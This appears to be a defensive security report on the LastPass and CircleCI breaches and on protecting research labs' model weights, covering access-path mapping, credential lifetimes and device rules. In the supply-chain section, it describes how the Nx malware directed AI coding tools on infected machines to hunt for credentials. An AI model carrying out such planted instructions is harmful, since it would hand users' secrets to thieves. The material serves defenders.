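CircleCI did not say how the malware reached the laptop. The file names suggest that somebody opened what looked like a media player, but they don't show whether the engineer downloaded it by chance, received it from a stranger or installed it for work. A rule about which programs people may install would help in all three cases, while training people to be wary of strangers would help only if a stranger sent it.

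CircleCI also did not say how long the stolen session remained valid. The company closed the engineer's account on 4 January, 19 days after the infection, so the intruder could have used the session until then if it had not already expired. Shorter sessions might have cut the intruder off before 22 December if CircleCI's sessions lasted for weeks, but would have done little if they already lasted only a day, because malware that stays on a laptop can copy a new cookie each time the engineer logs in. The intruder may also have needed the session only once, to generate a token.

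The third gap is the number of customers whose secrets the intruder copied. CircleCI said the data came from a subset of its databases and stores, which could mean a small share of its customers or nearly all of them. Its advice that every customer assume the worst doesn't show which, because that advice would have been wise in either case.

### A possible North Korean connection

CircleCI did not name the intruder. A year later, in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *North Korea Threat Landscape Update* (2024), Microsoft analyst Matthew Kennedy linked the breach to a group that Microsoft calls Jade Sleet and the US government calls TraderTraitor. The group works for the North Korean state and steals cryptocurrency. Kennedy also linked it to a breach at JumpCloud, a company that manages employees' logins and devices for other businesses. In both cases, he said, the intruders used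 the supplier to get into its customers' systems.

Kennedy mentioned the CircleCI breach in only part of one sentence and offered no evidence for the link. A listener could also take the sentence to mean that both companies had themselves blamed Jade Sleet, which CircleCI had not done in its incident report. Microsoft owns GitHub, which helped CircleCI investigate, so Microsoft's analysts may have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

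Other specialists have added little. The cloud security company Wiz (2023) lists the podcast as a reference in its entry on the CircleCI incident. But Wiz's *TraderTraitor*, a long, later profile of the group, describes the JumpCloud attack in detail and does not mention CircleCI.

The methods do fit. Wiz reports that the group sends developers fake job offers and programs with hidden malware. In 2024 it tricked a developer at Ginco, a Japanese cryptocurrency company that supplied the exchange DMM Bitcoin, into running a fake coding test. It then used stolen session cookies to get into Ginco's systems, which led to the theft of about $308 million from DMM Bitcoin. In February 2025 it infected the Mac of a developer at a supplier to the exchange Bybit and stole AWS session tokens before taking about $1.5 billion from Bybit.

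But both happened after the CircleCI breach, and many criminals who have nothing to do with North Korea steal session cookies. The names of the few customers who reported unauthorised access would be better evidence. If most of them dealt in cryptocurrency, that would support Kennedy's claim and help explain why there were so few. CircleCI did not name them in its report. Until someone publishes more, the North Korean link is a plausible judgement by one well-informed team.

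### The two breaches compared

The LastPass column below has two parts because the intruder needed both computers. The number of days for the home computer depends on whether one uses the ICO's starting date for all copying or LastPass's starting date for copying the customer database.

| | LastPass: developer's laptop | LastPass: senior engineer's computer | CircleCI: engineer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
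| Machine | MacBook Pro | Home desktop | Laptop, evidently a Mac |
| Owner of the machine | LastPass | The engineer | Apparently CircleCI, whose antivirus software was meant to protect it |
| Credential stolen | The developer's login; how is unknown | Master password and trusted-device cookie | SSO session cookie |
| How the intruder passed MFA | Acted under the developer's name after the developer had passed it | Used the trusted-device cookie to skip the second factor | Took over a session in which the engineer had already passed it |
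| What the person could do | Read source code repositories | Open a vault with keys to the backups | Generate access tokens for production |
| How the intruder overcame encryption | Did not: the SSE-C key was itself encrypted | Found the decryption key in the vault | Took encryption keys from a running process |
| Days from compromise to first copying | Unknown | 7 (ICO) or 27 (LastPass) | 6 |

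## Listing what a researcher's laptop can reach

In both breaches, an access path from an engineer's computer to the data existed before the intruder arrived. An access path is the chain of credentials and systems that leads from one computer to protected data. LastPass and CircleCI could have listed these paths in advance, and a research organisation can list the paths to its own model weights.

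### Working back from the data

Starting from the data works better than listing everything on the laptop. A working laptop holds dozens of credentials, most of which don't give access to anything important, and a list of them would miss any route to the data through a colleague's machine or an automated job.

1. Find every copy of the data. Model weights may be in the main checkpoint store, in backups, on a cluster's temporary disks and in copies that someone made for an evaluation. The LastPass intruder took backups and never entered the live service.
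2. For each copy, write down every combination of credentials that opens it. Note which credentials a person needs together and which are alternatives.
3. For each credential, write down every place where someone could read it, such as a file, a vault, a browser, a running program or a log. Add every account that could create a new credential with the same powers.
4. For each of those places and accounts, write down the people and computers that can open it, including administrators and anyone who can reset its password. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each chain ends at a particular person or computer.
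5. Look for one computer, account or person that supplies every part of a combination.

*User Account Access Graphs* (2019) formalized this kind of list for private individuals. It introduced a diagram that connects a person's accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents, with algorithms that search it for weaknesses and for ways the owner could get locked out. The lockout check is worth copying, because a company that removes too many access paths may be unable to restore a backup in an emergency.

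*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) gives such diagrams a score. A login that requires several credentials together is as secure as the strongest of them, while a login that accepts any one of several is as secure as the weakest. An account that requires both a weak password and a strong hardware key therefore scores as strong, but it scores as weak if it can be reset from an email account with a weak password. The study gave recovery email accounts in general a low score because it could not examine each one. A laboratory can likewise give a low score to anything on its list that nobody has checked.

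A diagram drawn once also goes out of date during an attack. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the method to show how access changes when a user or an intruder adds or removes credentials. CircleCI's engineer could generate production tokens, so a list of the tokens already on the laptop would have left out the most important path.

At LastPass, step 3 would have shown that two of the three secrets that opened the backups were in the same location, the targeted engineer's vault. Step 4 then leads from the vault to its master password, and from there to the home computer where the engineer typed it.

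LastPass did part of this analysis in August 2022, after the theft from the developer's laptop. According to the ICO, the company believed that the SSE-C key was still safely encrypted because the decryption key was not in the stolen code. But it did not consider the computers on which the four engineers opened their vaults, and an intruder was already inside one of them.

People find this kind of exercise harder than it looks. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, studied how 20 people had set up their online accounts and how those choices affected their overall security. Worries about usability and privacy kept participants from improving their set-ups. This was a small study of private accounts, and people would probably worry more about privacy if an employer were asking. The linked accounts at LastPass are still a reason for employers to ask about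 private logins, but only those that lead to the data.

### What a research laptop holds

The table lists the credentials that a machine-learning researcher's laptop commonly holds. Kubernetes is a system that runs programs across a cluster. A notebook is a web page for writing and running code on another machine. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and shares models, and an experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, records the settings and results of training runs. The credential lifetimes are common defaults, and administrators can change many of them, so whoever makes the list has to check the local settings.

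| Credential | How long it usually lasts | Works from another computer? | Can it create further credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster login key (SSH) | Until someone removes it; hours to a day if the cluster uses certificates | Yes, if the key is an ordinary file and the thief can reach the cluster | Often: users can usually add more keys to their own accounts |
| Cloud command-line login | About an hour for each access token; hours to months for the login that renews it | Yes, unless the company restricts networks or devices | Yes: it renews its own tokens, and some accounts can create permanent keys |
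| Kubernetes configuration | From 15 minutes to a year or more | Yes, if the thief can reach the cluster's control service | Sometimes, depending on the user's permissions |
| Notebook session | Until the notebook server stops, or days to weeks for a browser cookie | Yes, if the thief can reach the server | Indirectly: it can run code that reads credentials stored on the server |
| GitHub login | Until someone cancels it or nobody has used it for a year | Yes | Indirectly: private code often contains other credentials |
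| Model-hub token | Usually until someone deletes it | Yes | Usually not |
| Experiment-tracker key | Usually until someone deletes it | Yes | Usually not |
| Browser session for SSO | Hours to weeks | Usually | Yes: it can open a new login at every connected service |
| AI coding agent's login | Weeks or longer, because the program renews it | Usually | Rarely by itself, but the agent can use whatever else is on the laptop |

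A stolen cloud login can be used until the credential that renews it expires, which may be long after the one-hour access token does. With Amazon's login service for employees, the session behind the token lasts eight hours by default, and an administrator can extend it to 90 days. Microsoft's renewal tokens generally last 90 days, and the software gets a new one each time it uses the old one, so a login in regular use may never expire.

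A Kubernetes configuration file sometimes contains no secret. On Amazon's clusters, it usually contains an instruction to use the cloud login to request a token that works for 15 minutes. Anyone who has copied the cloud login can keep requesting tokens, so the Kubernetes entry on the list should point to the cloud login. Other clusters use certificates that last a year, and Kubernetes has no built-in way to cancel a single certificate early.

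Tokens for model hubs, experiment trackers and package libraries are easy to overlook, because people create them once and forget them. PyPI is the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a thief can use a long-lived PyPI token much later, even if the owner never noticed the theft. If a model-hub token can write as well as read, a thief can also use it to replace files that colleagues will download.

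AI coding agents, which write code and run commands for a researcher, generally work with the researcher's own permissions, so they can read the same files and use the same logins. They can also put credentials where nobody expects them. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests from many applications to many AI models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM's developers found cases where the agent Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into a response. If a company logged those responses, its logs contained the token too.

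### Packages that collected developers' credentials

Recent attacks on public software packages show what thieves look for on such machines. Programmers download Nx, a tool for building software projects, millions of times a week from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of it. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes code that searched the victim's computer for credentials and posted them to GitHub under the victim's account.

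GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) reports 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, mostly credentials for GitHub, npm, AWS and OpenAI. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, could still examine the posted files after GitHub had deleted most of them. About half the secrets still worked when the company checked, because deleting the files had not cancelled them.

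A day later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in 2,399 of these repositories. Of those secrets, 11,168 still worked, about ten times the number of working credentials the attackers had taken from the infected computers. A list that recorded only "GitHub token", and not the secrets in the repositories the token could open, would have missed most of the working credentials.

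The Nx malware also tried to get AI coding tools to do the searching. A third of the infected systems had at least one such tool. Of 366 systems on which the malware targeted the tools, only 95 produced the file it had asked for. GitGuardian attributes this largely to refusals, and some of the tools did state that they would not run what looked like credential theft. Some of the files may have been missing for other reasons, such as a tool that was not logged in. AI agents still belong on the list, because the malware got its file on about a quarter of the targeted systems.

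LiteLLM suffered two attacks of this kind in 2026. In March, according to PyPI, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release versions with credential-stealing malware. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so fetched the newest one. It said the attacks spread when thieves find publishing tokens on programmers' machines and use them to put malware into more packages.

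The malware from the second attack, on 21 October, ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. It looked for cloud, Kubernetes, Git and SSH credentials, saved browser logins and cookies, and the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. Researchers at Wiz told Help Net Security that the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after collecting them.

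In November 2026, attackers got into Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two malicious releases copied credential files for Azure, Git, Docker and Hugging Face, among others. The releases also requested new tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that the services issued any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder said that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential", and the same is true of a training job that can request them.

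Between them, the October and November programs searched for nearly everything in the table. The reports do not name notebook sessions or experiment-tracker keys, but both programs collected data that could contain them, such as browser cookies and environment variables.

Many of the infected machines were automated build machines rather than laptops. Hudson Rock, a security vendor that tracks stolen credentials, obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data taken in the March attack. Its *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) links 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. These are Hudson Rock's own figures. Help Net Security reports that another vendor, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations, but the two companies may have counted the same files. If a laboratory's build machines can read its checkpoint store, step 4 should include them.

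An attacker who compromised one GitHub employee's device gained access to about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. GitHub detected the intrusion on 18 May 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) attributes it to a tampered version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor.

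### A worked example

Mara, a fictional researcher, logs in each morning through her laboratory's SSO service with a password and a hardware key. The laboratory then gives her laptop a certificate that lets her log in to the cluster for 12 hours. The laptop also holds a cloud login that renews its access tokens for 30 days before she has to log in again. Her cluster account and her cloud account can both read the checkpoint store, because the administrator who set it up gave the whole research team access through both.

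Working back from the store gives four paths to Mara's laptop.

| Path | What the thief needs | How long it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cloud access: cloud login to checkpoint store | A copy of the cloud login | Up to 30 days |
| Cluster access: certificate to cluster to checkpoint store | A copy of the certificate and its private key | Up to 12 hours |
| Browser access: SSO session to a new certificate or cloud login | A copy of the SSO cookie | Until the session ends, plus the lifetime of whatever the thief created |
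| Use of the laptop itself | Malware running on the laptop | While the malware is there and the laptop is on |

Suppose malware copies the files once, at a random moment, and Mara doesn't notice. On average, the certificate will work for another 6 hours and the cloud login for another 15 days. The cloud login also works from any computer on the internet and gives the thief direct access to the store. With the certificate, the thief has to go through the cluster, where the laboratory might detect the intrusion.

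So the path to cut first is direct cloud access. The laboratory can remove the permission that lets Mara's cloud account read the checkpoint store from outside the cluster, while keeping her login, which she needs for other work. Her training jobs would still load checkpoints, and she would lose only the convenience of downloading one to her laptop.

Shortening the certificate's lifetime from 12 hours to 4 would leave the 30-day route to the same data open.

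After the laboratory removes Mara's direct access to the store, someone should check that a thief couldn't still reach it through her cloud account. If the account can edit the store's permissions, the thief could restore that access. If it can start a machine that is allowed to read the store, the thief could read the store through that machine.

Browser access comes next, because someone who steals the SSO cookie can request a new certificate when the old one expires. Requiring Mara to prove her identity again for each certificate would block that. None of these changes stops malware from using the laptop while she is logged in.

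### Why the number of holders matters

Mara is one of many people who can read the store, and an intruder needs to compromise only one of their computers. Let *p* be the chance that an intruder compromises a given person's computer in a year, and *n* the number of people with access. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Nobody has measured the compromise rate for researchers' laptops, so a *p* of 2 percent is only an illustration. At that rate, each holder has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that four holders all do is 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of at least one compromise.

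| People who hold the access | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

At LastPass, four engineers had access to the decryption keys. In a research team, it would not be unusual for forty people to have access to the checkpoint store. If each person's computer has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of the forty is compromised is 55 percent. Cutting the number of people to twenty lowers that to 33 percent, and so does halving the risk to each of the forty computers. Many laboratories could probably find twenty people who have not opened the checkpoint store for months, and removing their access takes almost no work.

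The formula assumes that compromises are independent, but colleagues install the same packages, often in the same week. If one bad package always infected all forty computers together, the yearly chance of at least one compromise would fall back to 2 percent, though the thief would get forty people's credentials at once. For a store that any one person can open, assuming independence therefore overstates the yearly chance of compromise.

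When a laboratory requires two people to act together, assuming that compromises are independent instead understates the risk. If each person has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both are compromised that year is one in 2,500 if compromises are independent, but one in 50 if the same package always infects both.

A similar attack happened at LiteLLM in October 2026. The attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it and a third's to delete the records. The company believes that the attacker got into one of its internal systems and took the engineers' tokens from that system's logs. The approval rule was meant to require two people, but one log file apparently held both people's tokens, just as the LastPass vault held credentials that should have been kept apart.

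OpenAI had a milder case in May 2026. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware in a widely used JavaScript library infected two employees' devices. OpenAI was introducing settings that would have blocked a package that new, but neither device had them yet. The thief took a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could reach. Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so it had to replace them. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reached customer data or its intellectual property, or had misused the stolen credentials.

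By treating compromises as independent, the formula also assumes that intruders choose targets at random. The LastPass intruder instead used stolen documents to pick a target, and a larger group gives such an intruder more computers to choose from. The real figure is therefore higher, by an amount nobody can calculate. The formula is useful for comparing two arrangements but not for forecasting.

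### How research access differs from production access

LastPass could limit its decryption key to four people because engineers seldom restore a database from a backup. CircleCI took production access away from nearly all its employees and kept running. A research team can't do either, because the people who train and evaluate a model may need to read its weights every day. The laboratory can still separate permission to load a checkpoint into a cluster job from permission to copy it elsewhere, though the two are often granted together. Most researchers load checkpoints daily but rarely need to copy them off the cluster.

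Model weights also take up far more space than the short strings of text that CircleCI's customers had stored, thousands of which can be copied in seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. That delays a thief who has to copy through a researcher's home internet connection much more than one who copies from the cloud store to another machine in a data centre. A model with eight billion parameters would take only about two minutes at the same speed. A laboratory also can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them, as CircleCI's customers could with their keys.

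Clusters are also shared, whereas each of the three computers in the LastPass and CircleCI breaches served mainly one employee. Dozens of researchers log in to the same few cluster machines and leave cloud keys and model-hub tokens in their folders there. *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) points out that servers often keep copies of the credentials people use to log in, which a thief can use to hop from one computer to the next. An intruder with administrator rights on a cluster's login machine might collect the credentials of everyone who uses it. Step 4 of the procedure would then list that machine under every researcher's name, so forty holders would share one point of failure.

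Finally, a training job often runs under the identity of the researcher who started it, so it can read every checkpoint the researcher can, whether or not it needs them. It also usually loads public packages of the kind that attackers have been altering. A bad package inside a job could reach the weights without touching anyone's laptop. The 12-hour limit on Mara's certificate would not stop it, because the certificate controls new logins and a running job can continue for weeks. The list therefore needs an entry for each kind of job, showing which checkpoints it can read and which it uses.

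## Deciding which computers may hold production access

The ICO fined LastPass for two practices. The company let employees, including the senior engineers who held the backup keys, open their employee vaults over the internet from personal devices. It also let them link their personal and work accounts, so one master password opened both. A research group has to make similar decisions about every computer on its list of access paths.

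### What the regulator expected of LastPass

UK data-protection law requires security measures that are "appropriate" to the risk, taking account of their cost and the technology available, but it does not specify which computers employees may use. To show that LastPass fell short, the ICO relied largely on guidance available before the breach, much of it from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency.

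The NCSC's October 2021 guidance on personal devices closely fits the LastPass engineer's case. When staff open company data in a browser on their own computers, the employer cannot reliably prevent data loss and does not know how secure the computers are. An intruder on such a computer can read what the browser displays and take the security tokens stored there. The NCSC's framework for assessing organisations also counts it as a failing if administrators do privileged work on devices the organisation does not manage.

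In its 2019 advice on linked accounts, the NCSC told buyers of password managers, including LastPass's, that "there needs to be good separation of home and work passwords". LastPass was promoting linked accounts to its customers at the time.

LastPass restricted its internal network to company laptops. Anyone who wanted company email on a phone had to enrol the phone first, so that administrators could wipe the company's data from it. But the network rule, which was the strictest, did not cover employee vaults, which held the keys to the customer backups.

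The ICO thought LastPass should have reviewed this after the Covid-19 pandemic, when many more people worked from home. The NCSC had said much the same to organisations in general. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds security warning over use of BYOD*, its specialist Luna R accepted that rushing personal devices into use had been justified during the lockdown but said it was time to undo the quick fixes. (BYOD, "bring your own device", means using personal devices for work.)

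The ICO would have accepted a rule requiring company devices either for all staff or only for those with access to the most sensitive credentials. When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users wherever they identify a risk. A laboratory can likewise begin by requiring laboratory-owned computers for the few people who administer the checkpoint store.

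### How the ICO set the penalty

In May 2025 the ICO proposed a penalty of £2,696,745. In November, after considering LastPass's objections, it set the penalty at £1,228,283. It rated the infringements as being of low seriousness, so the starting point could be no more than 10 percent of the legal maximum, which was 4 percent of the worldwide turnover of LastPass's parent group. LastPass wanted the ICO to count only the password business's turnover, but the ICO refused because the parent indirectly owned all of that business.

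The ICO started at 5 percent of the maximum fine and then took off 30 percent, citing the protections LastPass already had and the improvements it had made since. This reduction explains only part of the drop from the fine the ICO first proposed, and the published notice does not show how it calculated that amount.

A low rating may seem odd for a breach that affected 1.6 million people, and the ICO also called the infringements a significant contravention of the law. It gave four reasons for the rating:

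- the contents of the vaults had stayed encrypted
- LastPass had other security measures in place
- the intruder was skilled and fast
- there was no evidence of material harm to customers.

The first and last of these are weaker if thieves opened some of the stolen vaults, as US investigators believe happened to customers there.

The rating is also a poor guide to how much the choice of computer matters in a laboratory. At LastPass, customers' master passwords still protected the most sensitive data after the theft, but someone who copies a checkpoint through a researcher's login gets it in usable form.

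### Would the two rules have stopped the intruder?

A rule that only company computers could open employee vaults would have made the home desktop much less useful to the intruder. But both breaches also involved laptops with company security software. The intruder tampered with that software at LastPass, and at CircleCI it failed to detect the malware. CircleCI later used its device-management software to block that malware's behaviour.

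Engineers do most of their work on company computers, so intruders have good reason to target them. Compromises of company computers therefore do not show that these computers are less safe than personal ones.

The ICO claimed only that the rule would have "significantly reduced" the risk. That seems fair, though the reduction can't be measured. Under the rule, the intruder would have had to break into the engineer's company laptop. Nobody knows how the intruder got into the developer's laptop, so nobody can say whether the same method would have worked on the engineer's.

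The rule's effect would also have depended heavily on how LastPass enforced it. A written ban works only if engineers obey it. If the vault service had checked at each login that the computer was a company device, it could also have blocked the intruder's own computer, even though the intruder had the right master password and the stolen trusted-device cookie.

The ICO also said that separating the linked accounts would have added a layer of protection but would not necessarily have prevented the theft. The amount of protection depends on the device rule, as the table shows. The table is based on the assumptions that LastPass enforced the device rule technically and that the engineer chose different passwords for the two accounts.

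| | Work vault opens on any computer | Work vault opens only on company computers |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | The intruder gets the shared master password as soon as the engineer opens either account at home. This is what happened. | The intruder gets the shared master password but also needs access to a company computer. |
| Separate accounts | The intruder gets the work password once the engineer opens the work vault at home. | The intruder gets only the personal password. |

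Separate accounts alone would only have delayed an intruder who was willing to wait. The device rule would have helped more, and with both rules the keylogger on the home computer would not have captured the work password. But a company cannot easily check whether an employee has reused a password, which is one reason not to rely on separate accounts alone.

LastPass later adopted both rules. It banned employees from linking their accounts on 22 May 2023 and finished giving everyone a company phone on 31 December 2024, more than two years after the theft. Its current policy forbids work on personal devices and personal activity on company ones, and the company limits which websites its computers can open.

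It allows two main exceptions. With the security team's approval, staff may use a personal device to reach a virtual desktop, which runs on a company server and appears on the user's screen. They may also get permission to use a personal phone, but only for the app that confirms logins.

LastPass has not changed the feature for its customers. In November 2025, administrators at business customers could still recommend or require that employees link their accounts. They could also forbid it, and a research group that uses LastPass should do so.

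### Four kinds of computer

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, considers it reasonable to assume that intruders could compromise at least one ordinary workstation in any organisation connected to the internet. A research group should keep this in mind when choosing which computers may hold production access. The table compares the main options.

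| Computer | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to daily research | How to check the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal device | Very little | Old software, other people's use of the device, malware the employer can't see | None for the researcher, but more work for support staff | Try to log in from an unregistered computer |
| Managed laptop | Missing updates, and banned programs if the employer blocks them | Malicious packages, new malware, theft of sessions | Low, unless every package needs approval | Compare the devices in login records with the list of managed ones |
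| Virtual desktop | Files and keys being saved on the user's own computer | Keyloggers, screen capture and misuse of an open session | Some delay, plus the cost of servers | Try to copy a harmless test file out of it |
| Separate computer for privileged work | Malware from email, websites and research packages | Tampering before delivery, altered administration tools, the user's own mistakes | High for everyday work, low for occasional tasks | Try each privileged task from an ordinary laptop and confirm that it fails |

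**Personal devices** cost more than they appear to. The NCSC points out that the employer has to support more types of device, keep several operating systems updated and investigate incidents across all of them. If a researcher's own computer is infected, the laboratory may also need permission to examine it. The Government Security Group's *Government Cyber Security Policy* tells UK government departments to give staff managed devices by default. It allows personal phones and tablets only in limited circumstances and for lower-risk data. At most laboratories with reason to protect their model weights, the weights would not count as lower-risk data.

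Managed laptops vary a great deal. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes a basic managed set-up for general developers. It lets them run any application and visit any website, but requires software that detects malware. Most machine-learning researchers need something like it because they install packages all the time. Such a laptop probably wouldn't have had an outdated media server, but it would still run a malicious Python package.

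Managed laptops protect people only if the settings have reached the laptops, as the two infected devices at OpenAI showed. Whoever manages the laptops should count how many have each setting, and treat any laptop missing one as unmanaged. The count can still be wrong, because an intruder who has tampered with a laptop's detection agent may be able to make it report no problems.

AI coding agents add to the risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advised organisations in August 2026 to consider SSH keys and logged-in sessions when assessing how much damage an agent could do. It recommended giving each agent its own identity and running riskier ones in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with access only to what the task requires. On a managed laptop, a researcher can run the agent in a sandbox that includes a folder of code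 but not the cluster key or the browser's data.

**Virtual desktops** keep keys off the user's own computer, but the user still types and reads on that computer. A keylogger there can record a password typed into the virtual desktop, and malware may be able to control the open window. Specialists disagree about whether virtual desktops are secure enough for privileged work. Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests a specially isolated virtual desktop for organisations that can't afford separate physical computers. *Why Privileged Access Workstations Are Important*, from the IT news site Petri, advises against administering systems through general-purpose virtual desktops unless they are as locked down as a dedicated machine.

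Both positions make sense if the group also considers the computer on the user's desk. A locked-down virtual desktop opened from a managed laptop is a reasonable middle option for a small laboratory. If the LastPass engineer had opened one from the home computer, the keys would have stayed off its disk, but the intruder might have been able to watch the engineer use them.

**A separate computer for privileged work**, often called a privileged access workstation, avoids most of this because the researcher does nothing risky on it. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* recommends allowing only authorised users to sign in and only trusted programs to run, and blocking internet access. If the checkpoint store is in a commercial cloud, the group will have to allow connections to the cloud provider and block the rest. The NCSC published its own principles for these workstations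 in March 2025 (Cyber Tzar, *Privileged access workstations*, 2025).

The protection disappears if people connect to the workstation remotely from their everyday laptops, because malware on the laptop can use the connection too. They have to sit down at the workstation itself. The workstation can still connect to the store through a gateway, a server that records and controls connections, and Petri recommends using both the workstation and a gateway.

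Privileged workstations suit only a few tasks, because nobody could do machine-learning research all day on a computer without email, web search or new packages. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged Users Security Policy* divides administrative work into four tiers according to the damage a compromise could do, and requires privileged workstations only for the top two.

The department puts password resets in the lowest tier. A research group should copy this only if the people who do the resets cannot change the passwords of the store's administrators. Otherwise someone could take over the store from an ordinary helpdesk laptop.

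### The engineer's mistakes and the company's

CircleCI called its breach a systems failure and wrote that it was responsible as an organisation for building layers of safeguards. The ICO similarly held LastPass responsible for letting the engineer's home computer open the vault, although the flaw was in the engineer's own copy of Plex. UK law puts this duty on the company, so the ICO had little reason to consider the engineer's share of the blame.

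*The Role of Human Factors in the LastPass Breach* (Sugunaraj, 2024) puts more emphasis on individual behaviour. The engineer may have trusted the home computer because nothing had gone wrong with it before, and may have overlooked warning signs such as slow programs or delayed keystrokes. Sugunaraj recommends teaching employees about the penalties for breaking security rules. Sugunaraj also suggests profiling employees' personalities and appetite for risk to decide who needs more training, but accepts that many would object on privacy grounds.

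Sugunaraj calls these measures hypothetical because few details of the attack were public. The ICO's later notice does not mention any sign of the attack that the engineer could have spotted, and there may have been none, because a keylogger uses very little computing power. The ICO also did not say that the engineer had broken a company rule, and LastPass had allowed both the home logins and the linked accounts.

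Only the engineer could have updated Plex, so individual care did matter. LastPass could not inspect or update the engineer's computer, but it could have blocked that computer from accessing its vaults. Some of Sugunaraj's other advice is also for companies, such as reducing false alarms so that employees don't learn to ignore warnings.

It is harder to decide whether to threaten people with penalties. Sugunaraj cites research suggesting that people follow security rules more closely when they are sure of the consequences. The NCSC puts more weight on trust. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC releases principles for strengthening organisational cybersecurity culture* lists openness about security problems among the NCSC's principles, along with clear rules and responsible leadership. The NCSC later told leaders to avoid rushing to judgement, in guidance on serious attacks covered in Professional Security's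 *NCSC guidance on recovery*.

It seems sensible to reserve penalties for deliberate evasion, such as copying weights to a personal computer to avoid the rules, and to thank people who report their own mistakes quickly. A researcher who opens a suspicious file and expects to be punished may wait before telling anyone, and a few days' delay can be enough for a thief to copy the data. CircleCI learned of its intrusion from a customer, 13 days after malware infected an engineer's laptop. Neither breach settles whether fear of punishment delays reporting, since nobody has reported that engineers at LastPass or CircleCI hid anything.

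### A rule that a research group could adopt

The rule below assigns each kind of task to a computer.

| Task | Computer |
|---|---|
| Email, writing code and installing public packages | Managed laptop |
| Starting jobs and loading checkpoints inside the cluster | Managed laptop, through the cluster's login |
| Running an AI coding agent | Sandbox, with credentials of its own that can't read the checkpoint store |
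| Copying weights out of the cluster, opening backups, creating long-lasting keys or changing who can read the store | Privileged workstation |
| Confirming a login | Hardware key or company phone; a personal phone only for the login app |
| Any other work with the group's systems | Managed laptop; never a personal device without an exception |

In a group of forty, perhaps five people would need a privileged workstation, and they could share two if each person had a separate account. Keeping the two in different buildings would let someone restore a backup even if one workstation broke or was out of reach.

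The group should also write down what happens when a system can't tell whether a device is managed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *VDI, DaaS, or Local Secure Enclaves* recommends a fixed rule for this case, such as read-only access, an extra login check or refusal. The checkpoint store should refuse access, because even read-only access would let a thief copy the model weights.

Exceptions need the same care. According to NCSC's *Introduction to identity and access management*, an access policy should cover who is authorised, how people request access, when it ends and whether some operations need more than one person. For this group, the exceptions could work as follows:

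1. The person responsible for the checkpoint store decides, or a named deputy if that person is away. Nobody can approve their own request.
2. The request names the task, the device and the data. An exception for reading training results does not cover the weights.
3. Any exception that lets weights leave the cluster needs a second approver, who checks the request on a different computer.
4. Every exception ends on a date set when it begins, at most seven days later. The access system removes it automatically, and an extension needs a new request.
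5. In an emergency, one approver can allow access for 24 hours. Someone else reviews it on the next working day.

The time limits are a matter of judgement, and a group that travels often might choose longer ones. But somebody has to test that access ends on time. The simplest test is to grant a harmless exception and try to use it the day after it expires.

Suppose Mara, the researcher from the earlier example, breaks her laptop at a conference and asks to use her own computer for three days. Until the day she flies home, the group could let her open the experiment tracker from it to check whether her training run is still going. It would not let her log in to the cluster. If the run fails, a colleague can restart it from a managed laptop.

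The person who grants exceptions should review the list every few months. If researchers keep asking for spare laptops for conferences, the group should buy some. People who need special permission for ordinary work tend to stop asking and work around the rule.

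## Limiting what a stolen password, key or session can do

LastPass and CircleCI both had security software on their engineers' laptops, and the intruders got past it. A research group should therefore assume that an intruder will one day be using one of its approved computers. Several controls limit what that intruder can do next, but none works against every kind of theft. Intruders usually get around them by staying on the infected computer and waiting.

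### Removing standing access

An engineer has standing access to a system if their account can open it at any time. With access on request, the engineer instead names a task, and the access system gives the account the permission it needs for about an hour. A thief who takes over the account when no such permission is active can reach very little.

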